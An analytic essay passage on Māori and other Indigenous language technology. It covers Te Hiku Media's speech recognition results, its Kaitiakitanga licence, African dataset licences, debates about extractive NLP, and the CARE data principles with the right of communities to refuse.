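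Progress since then has been considerable. Leoni and colleagues report that the training data for Te Hiku Media's transcription model grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and its word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. Part of the gain may come from a better model design, which changed over the same period. The word error rate compares a transcript with what people said:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

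One new version improved this score but got worse at transcribing a common local pronunciation. Speakers in the region often pronounce the written "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier versions spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes turned *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", which is gibberish. If it recovered 30 missing words in a 1,000-word test but made this mistake ten times, it would remove 30 errors and add 20 (one wrong word and one extra word each time), so the error rate would still fall by one percentage point.

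The language specialists refused to release the version. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English, which includes words such as "happy", had weakened the link between the sound "h" and the spelling "wh". Adding about 90 hours of recordings rich in regional variation and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between languages fixed the problem and lowered the error rate further. The team accepted another new fault, a confusion between the tense markers *ko* and *kua*, because the sentences remained grammatical. A company that looked only at the score would probably have released the broken version, since it would have had no reason to care about this dialect.

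Eleven people work on the data science project, nine of them Indigenous. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* acknowledges funding from two government programmes, and the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) reports that the station bought its AI computer at half price. Community control of the technology therefore still depends on public money and chipmakers.

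Some language tools need much less data and computing power. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice that two researchers, Keegan and Eng, made from under eight hours of good recordings. The voice had a word error rate of 6.78% and can run offline on an ordinary computer. But a program that reads text aloud is far simpler than a chatbot, and nobody has shown that a small community could build a competitive general model this way.

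### What the Kaitiakitanga licence allows and forbids

Te Hiku Media regards itself as the guardian of the recordings in its archive, not their owner. Its *Kaitiakitanga* (Māori for guardianship) licence sets out what guardianship entails, with separate versions for different tools.

1. **The archive.** Te Hiku Media doesn't release its Māori data openly. Anyone who wants access must ask, and it decides according to *tikanga*, Māori customs and protocols. Any use must respect the people the data came from, and any benefit must return to them.
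2. **Access to the tools.** Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, outside developers may get access to its speech and language programs if their intentions fit Māori customs and values.
3. **The user's own recordings.** Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, an organisation that uploads interviews to Kaituhi, the transcription service, remains their guardian. It may share them with colleagues, and it can choose whether to let Te Hiku Media use them to improve the service.
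4. **Building rival systems.** Nobody may use Kaituhi to build Māori datasets or language models.
5. **Recordings by learners.** Rongo, a pronunciation app, processes speech on the user's phone. If users choose to share a recording, Te Hiku Media becomes its guardian, along with data such as their pronunciation scores. It may use both to improve its models, but only for purposes that fit the licence's values and support the language.

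A university could therefore use Kaituhi to transcribe its interviews with Māori farmers, but it could not use those transcripts to train a Māori chatbot.

The licence justifies these restrictions on the grounds that most Indigenous people lack the computers and staff to benefit from open data, so opening the archive would mainly help others. This is a persuasive reason to restrict large companies, but a less persuasive one to restrict a poor community elsewhere that could learn from the data. Ranathunga, who also works on languages with little funding, argues for sharing datasets, code and models. Te Hiku Media partly addresses this problem by putting requests from Indigenous communities first. But its *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) also admits that the small team can't answer everyone, so even a request the team would approve might go unanswered.

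Deciding each case separately lets the guardians consider things no general rule would foresee. It also makes the outcome hard to predict, especially as the guardians can change the licence whenever they see fit. Taiuru (2021), in *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, adapted the licence into versions with a simpler rule that lets people use and distribute data freely with the licence attached, but not sell it or use it commercially. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* makes the original licence the default for Māori cultural content from a New Zealand government lab, with Te Hiku Media's permission.

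A licence on an archive of an elder's recordings doesn't stop a company from collecting that elder's voice from a public video. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* warns that people who upload material to Google's services give Google the right to make new works from it, and that this right could cover training a model. Partly for such reasons, Te Hiku Media built its own app for Māori radio stations to share their programmes.

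### Between open and closed

African projects have tried several licensing compromises. *Swivuriso* (2025), a South African speech dataset, uses a standard open licence, although the paper says such licences often fail to protect local agency and Indigenous knowledge. *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026), *The Esethu Framework* (2025) and *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of South African terminology, add conditions.

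| Dataset or licence | Research | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| *Swivuriso* (CC BY 4.0) | Open to all | Open to all, with credit |
| *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* | Open to academic and nonprofit users | Only with written permission; no military use |
| Licence in *The Esethu Framework* | Open to all | African entities only |
| *Mafoko* (NOODL licence) | Open to African researchers with few barriers | Outside companies must negotiate and reinvest |

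Restricting commercial use to African companies gives them time to build products before richer competitors arrive, but it uses location as a stand-in for belonging. The rule might exclude a company that South Africans founded in London, yet it would admit a well-funded firm in Lagos with no connection to the language. Requiring outsiders to negotiate is more flexible, but somebody has to conduct the negotiations and check that the money reaches the people who supplied the data.

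### Communities that want something else

All these licences are based on the assumption that a community has, or wants, a dataset. Steven Bird, a linguist and computer scientist who works with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia, questions this. In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020), he warned that researchers who treat Indigenous languages as data they are free to take can bypass the local people with authority over that knowledge. Such work is extractive because outsiders take something valuable and most of the benefit goes elsewhere.

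Bird's *Must NLP be Extractive?* (2024) goes further and disputes the aim of building the same tools for all 7,000 languages. Institutions such as schools and publishers support about 500 languages. The other 6,500 or so are mainly oral and local, and their speakers generally use a "contact language" to deal with outsiders. Bird concludes that developers should build transcription and translation tools for contact languages, and let local people decide what, if anything, technology should do for the local languages. A patient who speaks one language at home and a regional English at the clinic might gain most from a program that understands her English.

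The main reply comes from Ranathunga, who expects people to shift towards the languages that AI supports as more of life moves online, and underrepresented languages to decline. Children whose language has no tutoring software or spelling checker would be at a disadvantage. Mistakes can also be dangerous. The Gates Foundation has warned that a model might translate a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her waters have broken as "thrown away water". Following Bird's advice could even speed up the decline Ranathunga fears, if good tools in the contact language gave young people another reason to use it at home. An AI-driven shift is still only a prediction, though, and schools, jobs and migration may matter much more.

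Bird and the coalition are also largely talking about different people. Even if the 6,500 local languages averaged 100,000 speakers each, they would have 650 million speakers, less than a fifth of the 3.4 billion people the coalition is targeting. Most of those people must therefore speak larger languages, for which ordinary translation and transcription tools make more sense. Māori does not fit neatly into a division by size, because it has relatively few speakers but also has schools, radio stations and a settled spelling. Te Hiku Media had its own purpose for speech recognition, and such a purpose is better evidence of what a community needs than its number of speakers.

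### CARE and the right to refuse

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019. *IKTRACE* (2026) describes them as filling gaps in existing data standards, which were mostly concerned with making data easy to find and reuse. The letters stand for four requirements:

- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples as a group should gain from the use of their data.
- **Authority to control:** they should govern how others collect and use it.
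- **Responsibility:** those who work with the data should show how their work supports the people it came from.
- **Ethics:** those people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, from collection to later reuse.

A company that offered free speech recognition could satisfy the first requirement but still fail the second, authority to control, if it never asked the community's permission. That authority means little unless it includes the right to refuse, which Te Hiku Media exercised when it rejected companies' offers to buy its recordings. The Open University's *Cultural Case Study* reproduces a passage arguing, on grounds of "self determination", that Hawaiians should decide whether Hawaiian appears on the language-learning app Duolingo.

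Supporters can cite Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which recognises a right to control cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, though the declaration isn't a binding treaty. They can also cite the technologist Amber Craig, who compares today's data collection with the Doctrine of Discovery, by which European powers claimed lands where other people already lived (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*). They can also argue that refusal is easier to reverse, since a community that shares its data may never get it back.

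Refusing to share knowledge can still harm the community. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* acknowledges that people who fear exploitation sometimes do not pass knowledge on even to their own relatives. This matters for the tribes of the far north because 84% of their members live elsewhere and may depend on online recordings to hear the local language.

It can also be unclear who has the right to refuse, because members of a group may disagree about the use of their data, as they may about moral norms. Taiuru writes that no single body represents all Māori, that the tribes are autonomous, and that most don't elect representatives. His principles let collective rights prevail over individual ones in some contexts. Suppose a woman wants to give recordings of her own voice to a company so that her grandchildren can have a Māori-speaking assistant, and her tribe objects. The tribe's objection is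 strong if the recordings contain sacred stories it entrusted to her, but much weaker if she is reading out recipes she wrote herself.

The right to refuse is therefore easier to defend for a particular collection, such as an archive, a ceremony or a set of interviews, than for a whole language, which no organisation owns. With a collection, the people responsible are known and outsiders have other ways to learn the language. Te Hiku Media, for example, can keep its elders' interviews out of a company's corpus, but that doesn't give it the authority to stop a teenager in Auckland from talking to a chatbot in Māori.
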